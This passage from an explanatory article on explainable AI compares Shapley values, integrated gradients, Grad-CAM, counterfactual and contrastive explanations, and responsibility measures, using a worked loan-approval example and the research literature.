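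| Conditional | +17/96 | −31/96 | −11/96 | −11/96 |

The conditional version gives Ana's age as much blame as her credit history, because knowing she is 30 reveals that her history is short. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes the same effect in a weighted sum, where an input with zero weight gets as much credit as one the model uses.

Researchers have long disagreed about whether to use interventional or conditional values. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend interventional values for almost every purpose because they think using conditional values confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional values for managing risk. They object that the interventional calculation runs the model on people who could not exist, in this example a 30-year-old with the long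 history of someone over 40, and that it can produce implausibly large scores for closely related inputs. Partial dependence plots can also rely on impossible combinations of inputs. One compromise is to keep the interventional approach but fill in only plausible combinations.

Ana needs the interventional version, because an explanation that blamed her age would wrongly imply that the lender's model uses it. A regulator looking for indirect discrimination might want the conditional version as well, because it shows that young applicants do worse even though age isn't an input. The conditional version is also harder to compute. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) notes that the explainer must first model how the inputs depend on each other, and *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) finds the results highly sensitive to sparse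 data. If only three past applicants share Ana's exact income and debt, those three determine the average.

Users of SHAP can easily miss that they have made a choice between conditional and interventional averages. Lundberg and Lee define their scores with conditional averages, but then assume independent inputs to make the computation practical. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) points out that this in effect uses interventional averages as a stand-in. Papers also differ in what they call "interventional". *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) calls drawing the missing inputs at random the "random baseline", and uses "interventional" for a more demanding method in which the filled-in values must follow from the known ones according to the real causes at work. If Ana could clear her debts only by leaving her job, that method would take the lost income into account.

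Another result makes the hidden comparison easier to see. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that an interventional Shapley value is an average of simpler scores, each of which compares the person with one other individual. Ana's scores break down like this:

| Ana compared with | Income | Debt | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben (approved) | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Cleo (approved) | 0 | 0 | −1 |
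| steady income, low debt, long history (approved) | 0 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Ana herself | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| unsteady income, high debt, short history (rejected) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| unsteady income, low debt, short history (rejected) | +1/2 | −1/2 | 0 |
| unsteady income, high debt, long history (rejected) | +1/2 | 0 | −1/2 |
| unsteady income, low debt, long history (rejected) | +2/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| **Average** | **+5/24** | **−7/24** | **−7/24** |

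The positive score for income comes entirely from comparisons with people the model also rejected. If the explainer compared Ana only with the three approved applicants, income would score 0 and the other two inputs would score −1/2 each. This comparison seems closer to what she wants to know, since she is presumably asking why she didn't get a loan when others did.

Work from 2025 and 2026 treats this choice as a central problem in using Shapley values. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* separates conditional, interventional and single-baseline scores, each with versions for a single prediction and for the whole model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the way of computing coalition values "often the most consequential modelling choice" and offers a checklist for reporting attributions. A lender that sent Ana her scores could make them much clearer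 by adding a line about the group it compared her with.

### Integrated gradients

Someone who has a neural network's files can use its gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly. The loan model has no gradients, because its inputs can only be 0 or 1. But the formula

F = I × (D + H − DH)

gives the same output as the model for all eight kinds of applicant and also accepts values in between, such as a debt level of 0.4. At Ana's position its gradients are 0 for income, 1 for debt and 1 for history, the same as LIME's narrowest fit.

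Gradients can also miss an input that matters. For an applicant with steady income, low debt and a long history, the gradients for debt and history are both 0, because either alone would be enough for approval. Sundararajan and his co-authors illustrate the problem with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although x is the only reason the output isn't 0. They argue that if a case and its comparison differ in only one input and get different outputs, a method should give that input a non-zero score. They call this requirement sensitivity.

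Their own method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline x′, which stands for the absence of whatever the network detects. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real case x and adds up the gradients on the way:

score of input i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

Here α is the fraction of the journey completed. The scores always add up to the difference between the two outputs, F(x) − F(x′).

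Suppose the baseline is (0, 0, 0), an applicant with nothing in her favour. Only income changes between this baseline and Ana, and income has no effect without low debt or a long history, so all three scores are 0. If the baseline is instead (1, 1, 1), an applicant with everything in her favour, debt and history worsen together on the way to Ana. The gradient for debt starts at 0, because the long history is still enough for approval, and rises steadily to 1. The gradient averages 1/2 and the debt input falls from 1 to 0, so debt scores −1/2. History also scores −1/2.

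| Baseline | Income | Debt | History | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0 | −1/2 | −1/2 | −1 |

The baseline thus acts as an unstated comparison case. The model rejects both Ana and (0, 0, 0), so there is no difference in outcome to explain, whereas it approves (1, 1, 1). The usual advice, from Sundararajan and colleagues, is to choose a baseline with an output near zero, such as a black image for an object classifier. That works for explaining why a network detected an elephant, but here it would lead the explainer to choose (0, 0, 0). Explaining a rejection requires a baseline that the model approves.

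If the baseline is a black image, every black pixel scores zero, because the formula multiplies by the difference between the case and the baseline. The darkest parts of a black cat therefore get no credit for the label "cat". Bodria and colleagues describe a variant, Expected Gradients, that averages the scores over several baselines.

A program approximates the integral with a sum over small steps. With 20 steps from (1, 1, 1), Ana's scores for debt and history are −0.525 each, a total of −1.05 instead of −1. With 100 steps, the total is −1.01. The method's developers found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the error within 5 per cent, and they advise users to check the total and add steps if it is too far off. They consider needing so few steps a major advantage over Shapley values, since a 100-by-100-pixel image has 10,000 inputs, which can be added in far too many orders to try them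 all.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" also requires that two networks get the same attributions if they give the same output for every possible input, however they are built. Integrated gradients meet this requirement, while DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation do not. The requirement offers less protection when the real inputs are yes/no, because smooth formulas that agree on every real applicant can still produce different scores. If H² replaces H in the formula for the loan model, all eight decisions stay the same, but Ana's scores from the baseline (1, 1, 1) become −2/3 for debt and −1/3 for history.

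Sundararajan and his co-authors claimed that integrated gradients was the only method satisfying certain axioms, but other researchers later found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of axioms that do single it out within a class of methods. Axioms can't settle which method is best, though, because different methods satisfy different reasonable axioms. For example, a function might return the smaller of two inputs, which are both 0 in the baseline and are 1 and 3 in the case being explained. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it remains the smaller all the way from the baseline to the case. Shapley values give each input half, because the output stays at 0 until both have risen. Sundararajan and his co-authors admit that preferring either answer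 is "somewhat subjective".

The method has nevertheless helped reveal faults. A network that classified questions treated the word "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. In a chemistry network, atoms with different neighbours received identical scores, which led the researchers to a flaw in the network's design. They also applied the method to a translation system, where "morning" received most of the score for the German word "morgen". The same calculation works on newer language models, producing a separate set of scores for each word or word fragment the model generates.

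### Saliency maps and Grad-CAM

An image classifier has too many inputs for a table of scores, so explainers draw the scores as a picture. The simplest kind is the saliency map of Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. It measures how much the network's score for a class, such as "dog", would change if each pixel changed slightly:

brightness of a pixel = the largest of |∂(class score)/∂(colour value)| over its three colours

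The program computes all these gradients in one backward pass through the network, so the map takes almost no time to produce. A bright pixel is one where a tiny change would affect the score most. The map doesn't show whether the change would raise or lower the score, because the formula discards the sign. It also doesn't show how much the pixel contributed, since gradients can be zero for inputs that matter.

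The bright pixels often fall on the object. Simonyan and colleagues used their maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition and had an error rate of 46.4 per cent. The winner's error rate was 29.9 per cent, but Simonyan's network had been trained only on image labels, without any information about where the objects were. The team also had to spread the marked area to pixels of similar colour, because the map might cover only the most distinctive part of an object.

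Pixel-by-pixel maps also often look noisy. SmoothGrad averages the maps from many copies of the photograph, each with random noise added. The result is usually more pleasing, but Bodria and colleagues warn that people judge maps by what they expect to see. In a photograph of a bird, they look for the bird's outline, even though the network may be relying on something else.

Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, gives up fine detail to show which region supports a particular label. It works on convolutional networks, which scan an image for patterns. Each layer of such a network produces a stack of feature maps, grids that record where in the image a pattern occurs. Later layers respond to more complex patterns, such as parts of objects. Grad-CAM uses the last of these layers:

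1. For each feature map Aᵏ, it averages the gradient of the class score over all the cells in the grid. The result, αₖ, estimates how much that pattern matters to the class.
2. It multiplies each feature map by its αₖ and adds the maps together.
3. It replaces negative totals with zero, since these areas probably belong to other classes.
4. It enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph and colours it as a heat map.

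In symbols, the heat map is max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ). Suppose one cell has a value of 4 on a map for stripes and 3 on a map for floppy ears, and the αₖ for "tiger cat" are 0.5 and −1. The cell's total is 2 − 3 = −1, so it stays blank. In the paper's networks, the last layer's grid was only 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels in a photograph 224 pixels wide. The heat map can therefore show that the network relied on the cat's body, but not that it relied on the stripes. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the heat map by a pixel-level gradient map to restore the detail.

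Unlike many earlier maps, these change with the label. When the model is asked the colour of a fire hydrant in a photograph, the map for "red" covers the red lower part and the map for "yellow" covers the cap. In one test, 43 online workers saw pictures that each highlighted one of two kinds of object in a photograph, and had to say which kind was highlighted. They were right only 61 per cent of the time with Guided Grad-CAM, and 44 per cent with the pixel-level map alone.

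Selvaraju and colleagues also used Grad-CAM to find a bias in a network they had trained to tell doctors from nurses. The training photographs were the top 250 image-search results for each. The heat maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network was labelling female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the training data, 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. The network was right about 82 per cent of its test photographs. The researchers then added more female doctors and male nurses, keeping the total the same, and the retrained network scored 90 per cent on a more balanced test set. The heat maps helped them find the problem, but a highlighted face could mean many things, so they also needed the pattern of mistakes and the counts from the training data to establish that the network had learned a gender stereotype.

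A heat map can also look convincing while explaining the wrong output. In one test of Grad-CAM, researchers altered a photograph of a dog and a cat, too slightly for people to notice, so that the network gave "airliner" a probability above 99.99 per cent. When they used Grad-CAM to find the regions that supported "boxer" and "tiger cat", it still highlighted the dog and the cat. They present this as evidence of robustness, but those heat maps don't explain why the network answered "airliner".

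## Answering why this outcome rather than another

Someone who saw a network label a photograph of a dog and a cat "airliner" would probably ask why it didn't answer "dog". The first of the four major findings in Miller's review is that people ask why an event P happened rather than some other event Q, not simply why P happened. He calls P the fact and Q the foil, terms from the philosopher Peter Lipton. An answer that addresses both is a contrastive explanation.

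The right answer depends on the foil, the alternative the asker has in mind. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" explains why she opened it rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot was a reason to do either. If the asker had expected Michael to open the door, the answer has to mention something that set Elizabeth apart from Michael.

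### The difference condition

Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, asks what separates the causes that explain an event from those that don't. Oxygen and a spark both cause a fire, but normally only the spark explains it. Under his difference condition, a contrastive explanation of why P happened rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of Q's failing to happen. A spark can explain why one barn burned and the barn next door didn't, because both contained oxygen but only the first had a spark.

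Miller illustrates the idea with an imaginary program that identifies arthropods from a few features:

| Type | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

An explanation of why a program labelled an image "spider" rather than "beetle" can cite the animal's eight legs, since beetles have six. It doesn't need to mention stingers, which neither animal has. If the question is why "beetle" rather than "fly", the explanation has to cite the number of eyes, because both animals have six legs and differ only in their eyes. Lipton argues that contrastive questions are generally easier to answer than plain ones because the explainer needs to give only a difference, not every cause. But spiders and beetles also differ in their eyes and wings,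 so requiring a difference doesn't by itself determine that the explanation should cite legs.

The same method gives Ana's high debt as the answer when she is compared with Ben, and her short history when she is compared with Cleo. Both answers are true but incomplete. The condition works less well when Ana is compared with the applicant who has both low debt and a long history, because a list of their differences doesn't show that changing just one would have been enough to change the outcome.

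A contrastive answer states what Ana is being compared with. Attribution methods also compare her with something, such as a baseline or an average applicant, but she has to work out what.

### Kinds of contrast, and questions without one

The philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber distinguish four kinds of explanatory question, which Miller adopts:

| Kind | Ana's version |
|---|---|
| Plain fact | Why did the model reject me? |
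| P-contrast (between properties) | Why did the model reject me rather than approve me? |
| O-contrast (between objects) | Why did the model reject me but approve Ben? |
| T-contrast (between times) | Why did the model reject me now, when it approved me last year? |

O-contrasts and T-contrasts compare two actual cases, but a P-contrast has only one. Ana was not approved, so the explainer has to construct a case in which she was. *Contrastive Explanation* similarly distinguishes "Why P rather than Q?", where Q is hypothetical, from "Why P but Q?", where Q happened in another situation.

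Most researchers in Miller's review think that every why-question has a foil, even if the asker doesn't mention it. Van Bouwel and Weber disagree. They argue that people ask contrastive questions when something surprises them, but ask plain-fact questions out of curiosity about how something fits into the world. In their view, a good answer to a plain-fact question traces an unbroken chain of causes. Weber and Van Bouwel (2009), in *Causation, Unification, and the Adequacy of Explanations of Facts*, note that Wesley Salmon had already recognised two types of explanation, one that gives causes and one that fits a fact into a unified view of the world.

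Lipton showed that answering "Why P rather than not-P?" means giving all the causes of P. Reading "Why P?" this way therefore doesn't shorten the answer, and so doesn't rescue the general claim. An engineer who wants to know how the model turned a form into a rejection may want the whole process explained, as Van Bouwel and Weber suppose.

In practice, people often don't state the foil they have in mind. Other people are good at guessing it from language and tone. They can also rule out foils whose history differs too much from that of the fact. Nobody asks, for example, why Elizabeth opened the door rather than becoming a dentist. Miller suggests that software could ask the user for the foil, infer it from gestures or eye movements, or assume that the user expected whatever is normal. A stated foil also shows which part of the model the user doesn't understand. Miller complains that most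 software built for contrastive questions wastes this information by explaining the fact and the foil separately and in full, which leaves the user to find the difference.

### Searching for the nearest changed input

A counterfactual explanation describes a slightly changed version of Ana's application that the model would accept. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives such explanations a standard form: the model returned score p because certain variables had certain values, and it would have returned score p′ if those variables had had these other values and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally, the change is as small as possible.

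To find such a change, a program looks for the record x′ with the lowest value of

λ × [b(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's real record, b(x′) is the model's output for the changed record, y′ is the output the person wants, and d is the distance between the two records. The first term penalises a changed record that misses the desired output, and the second penalises one that is far from the original. The program starts with a random x′ and adjusts it to lower the total, then repeatedly increases λ and readjusts x′ until the output is close enough to y′. It runs this search from several random starting points because any one search may get stuck. For a neural network, it can use the optimisation technique that trained the network, but hold the weights fixed and change the input.

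The loan model is small enough to need no search. The earlier one-entry changes to Ana's form already give her two counterfactuals:

- If your debt had been low, the model would have approved your loan.
- If your credit history had been long, the model would have approved your loan.

These changes turn Ana's form into Ben's and Cleo's, so the counterfactuals give the same reasons as the comparisons with those two applicants.

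When inputs are numbers, the explainer has to decide how many dollars of income are as large a change as one year of credit history. As a first choice, Wachter and colleagues propose this measure of distance:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of input k, a measure of how far people typically are from the middle value. An input that varies widely from person to person can therefore change a lot while the altered record still counts as close.

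Wachter and her co-authors show how much the measure matters with a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average (GPA) and entrance-exam score. They asked what each student would have needed for an average prediction. For one white student, three measures of distance gave three answers:

| | GPA | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| The student's real record | 2.7 | 18.3 |
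| Squared differences, unscaled | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared differences, scaled by each input's spread | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Absolute differences, scaled by MAD | 2.7 | 34.9 |

Without scaling, a one-point change in GPA counts the same as a one-point change in the exam score, so the search raises the GPA to an impossible 8.4. The version scaled by median absolute deviation (MAD) changes only the exam score. Using absolute differences tends to leave most inputs unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

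For the two black students in the example, the counterfactuals required both a higher exam score and a change of race to white. This proves that the network's predictions for them depended on race. The white students' counterfactuals left race unchanged, although the same network made their predictions. So a counterfactual that leaves an input unchanged is not evidence that the model ignores that input.

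### Plausible, varied and achievable changes

The dog-and-cat photograph that the model labelled "airliner" is also a nearby input with a different output, but nobody could learn from it what an airliner looks like. Wachter and colleagues conclude that a counterfactual must come from a possible world, and that this matters at least as much as closeness. For their second example, a model that predicts diabetes, they keep every variable within the range of the training data. This rule would exclude a GPA of 8.4 but still allow a 30-year-old with 35 years of credit history, because each number is possible on its own.

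A single counterfactual may also describe a change the person can't make. If the lender told Ana only about her credit history, she might wait for years without learning that she could pay off her debt instead. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest offering several different counterfactuals.

A stricter remedy is to search only among changes the person could feasibly make. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, call this restriction actionability, and use "algorithmic recourse" for explanations that follow it to help someone change a decision. But nobody can change their race, so a recourse program would list only higher scores as a change for the black law students, which would remove the evidence of bias.

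### Sufficient reasons and anchors

Ana could also ask what guaranteed her rejection. A sufficient reason is a set of entries that guarantees the model's output whatever the other entries are, and that would lose this guarantee if any entry were removed. Hers is "high debt and short history". Two of the eight kinds of applicant fit this description, and the model rejects both.

A counterfactual takes one query to confirm, but a sufficient reason can take a great many. If a model has 30 yes/no inputs, checking every case covered by a two-entry reason takes 2²⁸ queries, about 268 million. Anchors, a later method from the makers of LIME, accept a rule that is almost always right and estimate how often from a sample. They score a rule on two measures:

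- Precision is the share of the people who fit the rule who get the same output as the person in question.
- Coverage is the share of all people who fit the rule.

The program looks for the rule with the widest coverage among those whose precision reaches a threshold, such as 95 per cent.

| Rule for Ana's rejection | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| High debt | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Short history | 3/4 | 1/2 |
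| High debt and short history | 1 | 1/4 |

Only the last rule passes. But if just one applicant in 100 resembled Cleo, and the other seven kinds of applicant were equally common, "high debt" would have a precision of about 98 per cent and would pass on its own. Ana's explanation would then leave out her credit history, even though a longer history would have got her the loan.

### How the two kinds of answer fit together

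Sufficient reasons and counterfactuals contain the same information in different forms. In this table, a counterfactual is a smallest set of entries whose change would reverse the decision:

| Applicant | Sufficient reasons | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Ana (rejected) | debt and history | debt; history |
| Everything favourable (approved) | income and debt; income and history | income; debt and history |
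| Nothing favourable (rejected) | income; debt and history | income and debt; income and history |

Every counterfactual shares at least one entry with every sufficient reason, because the output cannot change while all the entries of a sufficient reason stay fixed. Conversely, any set of entries that overlaps every counterfactual guarantees the output, because keeping those entries fixed blocks every way of reversing the decision. Anyone with the full list of one kind can therefore work out the other by finding the minimal sets that overlap every set on the list.

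This works only with the full list of counterfactuals. If the lender gives Ana the one about debt but not the one about history, she will infer that high debt alone guarantees rejection, which Cleo's approval disproves.

Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, use a method related to sufficient reasons to answer questions with a stated foil. A student might ask a degree-planning program why it recommends a course on cybersecurity instead of one on computational finance. The method adds the student's choice to the planning problem as a requirement, then finds a minimal set of constraints that together rule out any better plan containing that course. A language model then explains these constraints in prose. When given the constraints arranged in a graph, the model included more of the relevant reasons and made fewer errors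 than when it wasn't given them. The method requires a problem with written constraints, so it can't be applied directly to a black box.

### Changing the form and changing the world

A counterfactual describes a change to the model's input, but a person can only change things in the world. *From What Ifs to Insights* (2025) compares counterfactuals in explainable AI with those in causal inference, the study of the effects of actions, and lists what is modified as one of the differences. Bjøru and colleagues use "counterfactual" only for the causal kind to avoid confusion.

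Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, show how the two come apart when someone changes jobs. Suppose a lender gives one point for each $1,000 of income and five for each year in the applicant's current job, and approves anyone with 60 points:

| | Income | Years in job | Points | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $45,000 | 2 | 55 | reject |
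| Counterfactual: $5,000 more, all else the same | $50,000 | 2 | 60 | approve |
| Take a new job that pays $5,000 more | $50,000 | 0 | 50 | reject |
| Wait six months for a $2,500 raise | $47,500 | 2.5 | 60 | approve |

An applicant who follows the advice by changing jobs ends up further from approval than before, but one who waits needs only half the raise in the counterfactual.

Causal recourse searches over actions instead of entries. It looks for the action a with the lowest cost for which

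b(x after a) = approve

To calculate "x after a", the explainer needs a causal model of how each action affects every entry. Wachter and colleagues left causal models out because accurate ones are hard to build and hard to explain to the public. They also note that people can use counterfactuals to look for mistakes in their data. If the lender had recorded Ana's debt wrongly, correcting it would change only that entry, so the simple method would be the right one. It is less suitable for advice about what to do next.

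### What else a useful counterfactual assumes

The link between entries and actions is one of four assumptions that Barocas and colleagues identify. Another is that the training data can show which changes are equally large. Based on its data, one lender might treat $5,000 of income as equal to a year in a job, while a competitor might use $10,000. Suppose an applicant could get a loan from either lender by earning $8,000 more or by staying in the job for another year. The first lender would calculate a distance of 1.6 for the extra income and 1 for the extra year, and recommend staying. The second would calculate 0.8 and 1, and recommend earning more. Neither calculation measures how hard each change would be for the applicant.

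Counterfactuals also don't account for the person's concerns beyond the loan. Someone who needs a new job for its health insurance won't stay in her current job to improve a credit score. An applicant told only to earn more and owe less may change jobs for higher pay, unaware that the lender counts her years in the current one.

Finally, the advice assumes that the model will not change, that moving in the recommended direction always helps, and that the only outcomes are approval and refusal. Lenders retrain their models regularly, so Wachter and colleagues propose that the law treat a counterfactual as a promise that the lender must keep. A model might favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, so an applicant who waits too long could lose the advantage. Loans also come with different interest rates, and a lender could tell applicants only how to get the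 loan that earns it the most.

American credit law has long required lenders to give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, in practice no more than four, rather than a counterfactual. Official guidance suggests choosing the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average, either of all applicants or of those who just qualified. These may be the hardest things to fix, whereas a counterfactual identifies the smallest change that would get the applicant approved. A principal reason can also be as vague as "length of residence", without saying whether it was too long or too short. Barocas and colleagues see principal reasons as helping to justify the decision and counterfactuals as helping someone get a better one.

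Giving people more counterfactuals reduces these problems, but it can expose a model that the lender wants to keep secret. In the loan model, Ana's letter would show that a steady income plus either low debt or a long history leads to approval. An applicant with low debt and a long history but no steady income would learn that income was the obstacle. If the two applicants compared letters, and knew that improving an entry never hurts an application, they could reconstruct the whole rule.

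### Whether people prefer contrastive answers

Miller's case rests mostly on how people explain things to each other. Experiments with software give it weaker support.

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) studies programs that choose actions based on beliefs, desires and intentions. In one example, a program fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. A full explanation of why it did so has six parts, including that a colleague was out of her office and that the program prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. A contrastive explanation, of why it took its own card instead of a colleague's, has two parts: it had a card, and it preferred to use its own. Across 1,000 randomly generated sets of plans, the length of the typical contrastive explanation stayed about the same even when full explanations grew beyond ten parts.

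Winikoff then recruited people online and showed them three scenarios with a pancake-making robot and three with a search-and-rescue drone. One group saw full explanations, one saw contrastive explanations and one saw none. He analysed 104 of the 161 responses, or about 35 per group. At the end, everyone compared the full and contrastive versions. They preferred the contrastive version in two scenarios and the full version in two others, with no significant preference in the remaining two.

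The results were clearer for trust, which was significantly higher with contrastive explanations than with full ones for both the robot and the drone. On a five-point scale, the median for the robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17, though Winikoff elsewhere gives the two figures for full explanations in the opposite order. But neither kind of explanation differed significantly from no explanation, where the medians were 3.33 for the robot and 3.5 for the drone. In two scenarios, people who saw no explanation were more confident that the system had acted correctly than people who saw a full one.

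The study is small, and Winikoff excluded 27 people whose short and long trust ratings disagreed, which could have affected the trust results. The contrastive group reported better understanding in only one of the six scenarios, which could easily be chance. Winikoff's account of the mixed preferences is more useful. In one scenario where people preferred the full explanation, the contrastive explanation said why the robot had flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, but left out that the pancake was ready to flip, which may have been what people wanted to know. He recommends letting users state the foil themselves.

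Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, report a larger survey, carried out in 2022, with 698 American participants in the analysis. Each read about one of six situations, such as a loan refusal, a medical diagnosis or a film recommendation, and ranked six explanations of it:

- a complete list of the causes
- a counterfactual
- a contrast with someone who got the opposite outcome
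- a contrast with the person's own past
- a brief comparison with someone who got the same outcome
- a detailed comparison of that kind

Overall, participants rated the complete list highest on every measure, including how understandable, useful and trustworthy it was. For the loan refusal, however, the most popular explanations were the counterfactual and the contrast with someone who got the loan. A refused borrower has an obvious foil, getting the loan, but someone looking at a film recommendation may have none. This fits Van Bouwel and Weber's view better than the claim that every why-question is contrastive.

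The survey can't show whether people disliked the contrast or the brevity, because all three contrastive explanations were short and the complete one was long. It also measured people's opinions of the explanations, not what they learned from them.

The participants' comments suggest that the choice of comparison matters too. Thirteen people didn't want any comparison, and another 14 objected to being compared with other people. On average, those 14 ranked the counterfactual first. For an applicant who shared their view, a letter about how her own application could have succeeded would be better than one about Ben or Cleo.

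## Choosing which causes to mention and how to tell them

An explainer who knows the foil may still have several causes to choose from. If Ana asks why the model rejected her rather than approving her, high debt and a short credit history are both correct answers, and with a larger model there might be dozens. Miller's other three findings are that people choose one or two causes in a biased way, want causes rather than probabilities, and fit what they say to the person who asked.

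### Which causes people pick

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky wrote a story, a few paragraphs long, about a Mr Jones who dies when a truck hits his car on the way home. When another psychologist, Denis Hilton, drew the story's causal chain, he needed more than 20 events and 30 causes, which is more than anyone would list when explaining the accident.

In one version of the story, Mr Jones takes an unusual route to enjoy the view along the beach. In the other, he takes his normal route but leaves a little early. Both versions include the same other causes, such as a yellow light on his way and the drugs the truck's teenage driver has taken. Participants imagined that they belonged to Mr Jones's family and completed a sentence beginning "If only". They tended to undo whichever detail was unusual in the version they had read, the route or the early start, and did not simply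 pick the least likely event. When Kahneman and Tversky asked people to take the side of the truck driver's family instead, they more often undid something the driver had done.

People also tend to focus on events that someone could control. In a study by Girotto and colleagues, a Mr Bianchi comes home late and finds his wife unconscious, and she later dies. He was late because he stopped at a bar and because of three things he couldn't control, such as unusual traffic. When participants imagined how things could have turned out differently, they overwhelmingly removed the stop at the bar, wherever it came in the sequence. They were less inclined to remove a stop that an asthma attack had forced on him. McCloy and Byrne later gave the main character several free choices, and people were more likely to name inappropriate ones, such as stopping for a burger, as causes than appropriate ones.

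These studies mostly asked people what they would undo, which isn't quite the same as asking for an explanation. But Miller reports similar preferences when people select explanations. Hilton and Slugoski discuss the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. The explosion required both faulty seals and atmospheric oxygen, but only the seals sound like an explanation, because every shuttle launches through oxygen and most have working seals. In one experiment, ice on a road caused an accident. Participants thought the ice explained the accident best if someone had deliberately sprayed water on the road, less well if someone had spilled it unintentionally, and worst if it came from a storm.

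An explainer that copied these habits would need more information than the model's rule. Suppose that one in ten of a lender's applicants has high debt and half have short credit histories. Ana has both problems, but her debt is the more unusual one, and she can reduce it, while she can only wait for her history to lengthen. A person explaining her rejection would probably mention only the debt.

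### Measuring responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, give a formula for how much a cause matters:

responsibility = 1 / (N + 1)

A cause scores 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. Anything that isn't a cause scores 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the six supporters could have reversed the result alone, so N is 0 and each scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other supporters would have to switch sides before any one supporter could change the result, so N is 5 and each scores 1/6.

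The loan model gives these scores:

| Applicant | Income | Debt | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (rejected) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Nothing favourable (rejected) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Everything favourable (approved) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Ana's debt scores 1 because low debt alone would have got her the loan. For the applicant with nothing favourable, improving one entry could make a difference only after another had improved, so each of the three entries scores 1/2. Miller loosely paraphrases the measure as the number of changes needed to prevent the outcome. Taken literally, that would give Ana's debt a score of 1/2.

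Gerstenberg and Lagnado tested a version of the measure on teams playing a simple game. Each player counted the triangles in a picture, and the team won or lost depending on the combined accuracy of their counts. The players then rated how responsible each person was for the result. The measure predicted their ratings better than either a simple counterfactual test or a rival model based only on each player's counting error. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, describes the match with human judgement as qualitative, so the exact fractions shouldn't be taken too seriously.

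The scores for the approved applicant also fit a preference that Lipton describes. In his example, a beetle grows long wings at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. Lipton argues that temperature explains the long wings better than either mutation does, because the wings need the right temperature whichever mutation the beetle has. Steady income has the same role in the loan model as temperature does in this example, and it scores highest.

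The measure works less well for the applicant with nothing favourable. It gives income, debt and history the same score, although approval requires a steady income and only one of low debt or a long history. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) points out this flaw in an example with the same structure and proposes dividing responsibility with Shapley values instead, which for this applicant gives 2/3 to income and 1/6 each to debt and history.

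Responsibility also can't rank Ana's debt against her history, because both score 1. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) considers a refined definition of cause that takes into account what is normal. A program could use something like this to break the tie, but someone would first have to decide whether "normal" means typical of the lender's applicants, its successful borrowers or the whole population.

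### Causes and probabilities

Miller also reports that a statistic makes a poor explanation unless it comes with a cause. He summarizes this finding as "probabilities probably don't matter", though he says that truth and likelihood do matter.

He borrows an example from Josephson and Josephson. Someone draws a red ball from a bag that contains only red balls. "All the balls in the bag are red" explains why a red ball came out, but it doesn't explain why this ball is red. An explanation of that would have to say that somebody painted it. Similarly, a student who asks why she got 50 per cent in an exam won't be satisfied to hear that most of the class got about 50 per cent.

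The loan model rejects three of the four kinds of applicant with high debt. The lender could truthfully tell Ana, "We reject 75 per cent of applicants with as much debt as you", but that wouldn't explain why the model rejected her and not Cleo, who has the same debt. The difference is Ana's short history, which the statistic leaves out.

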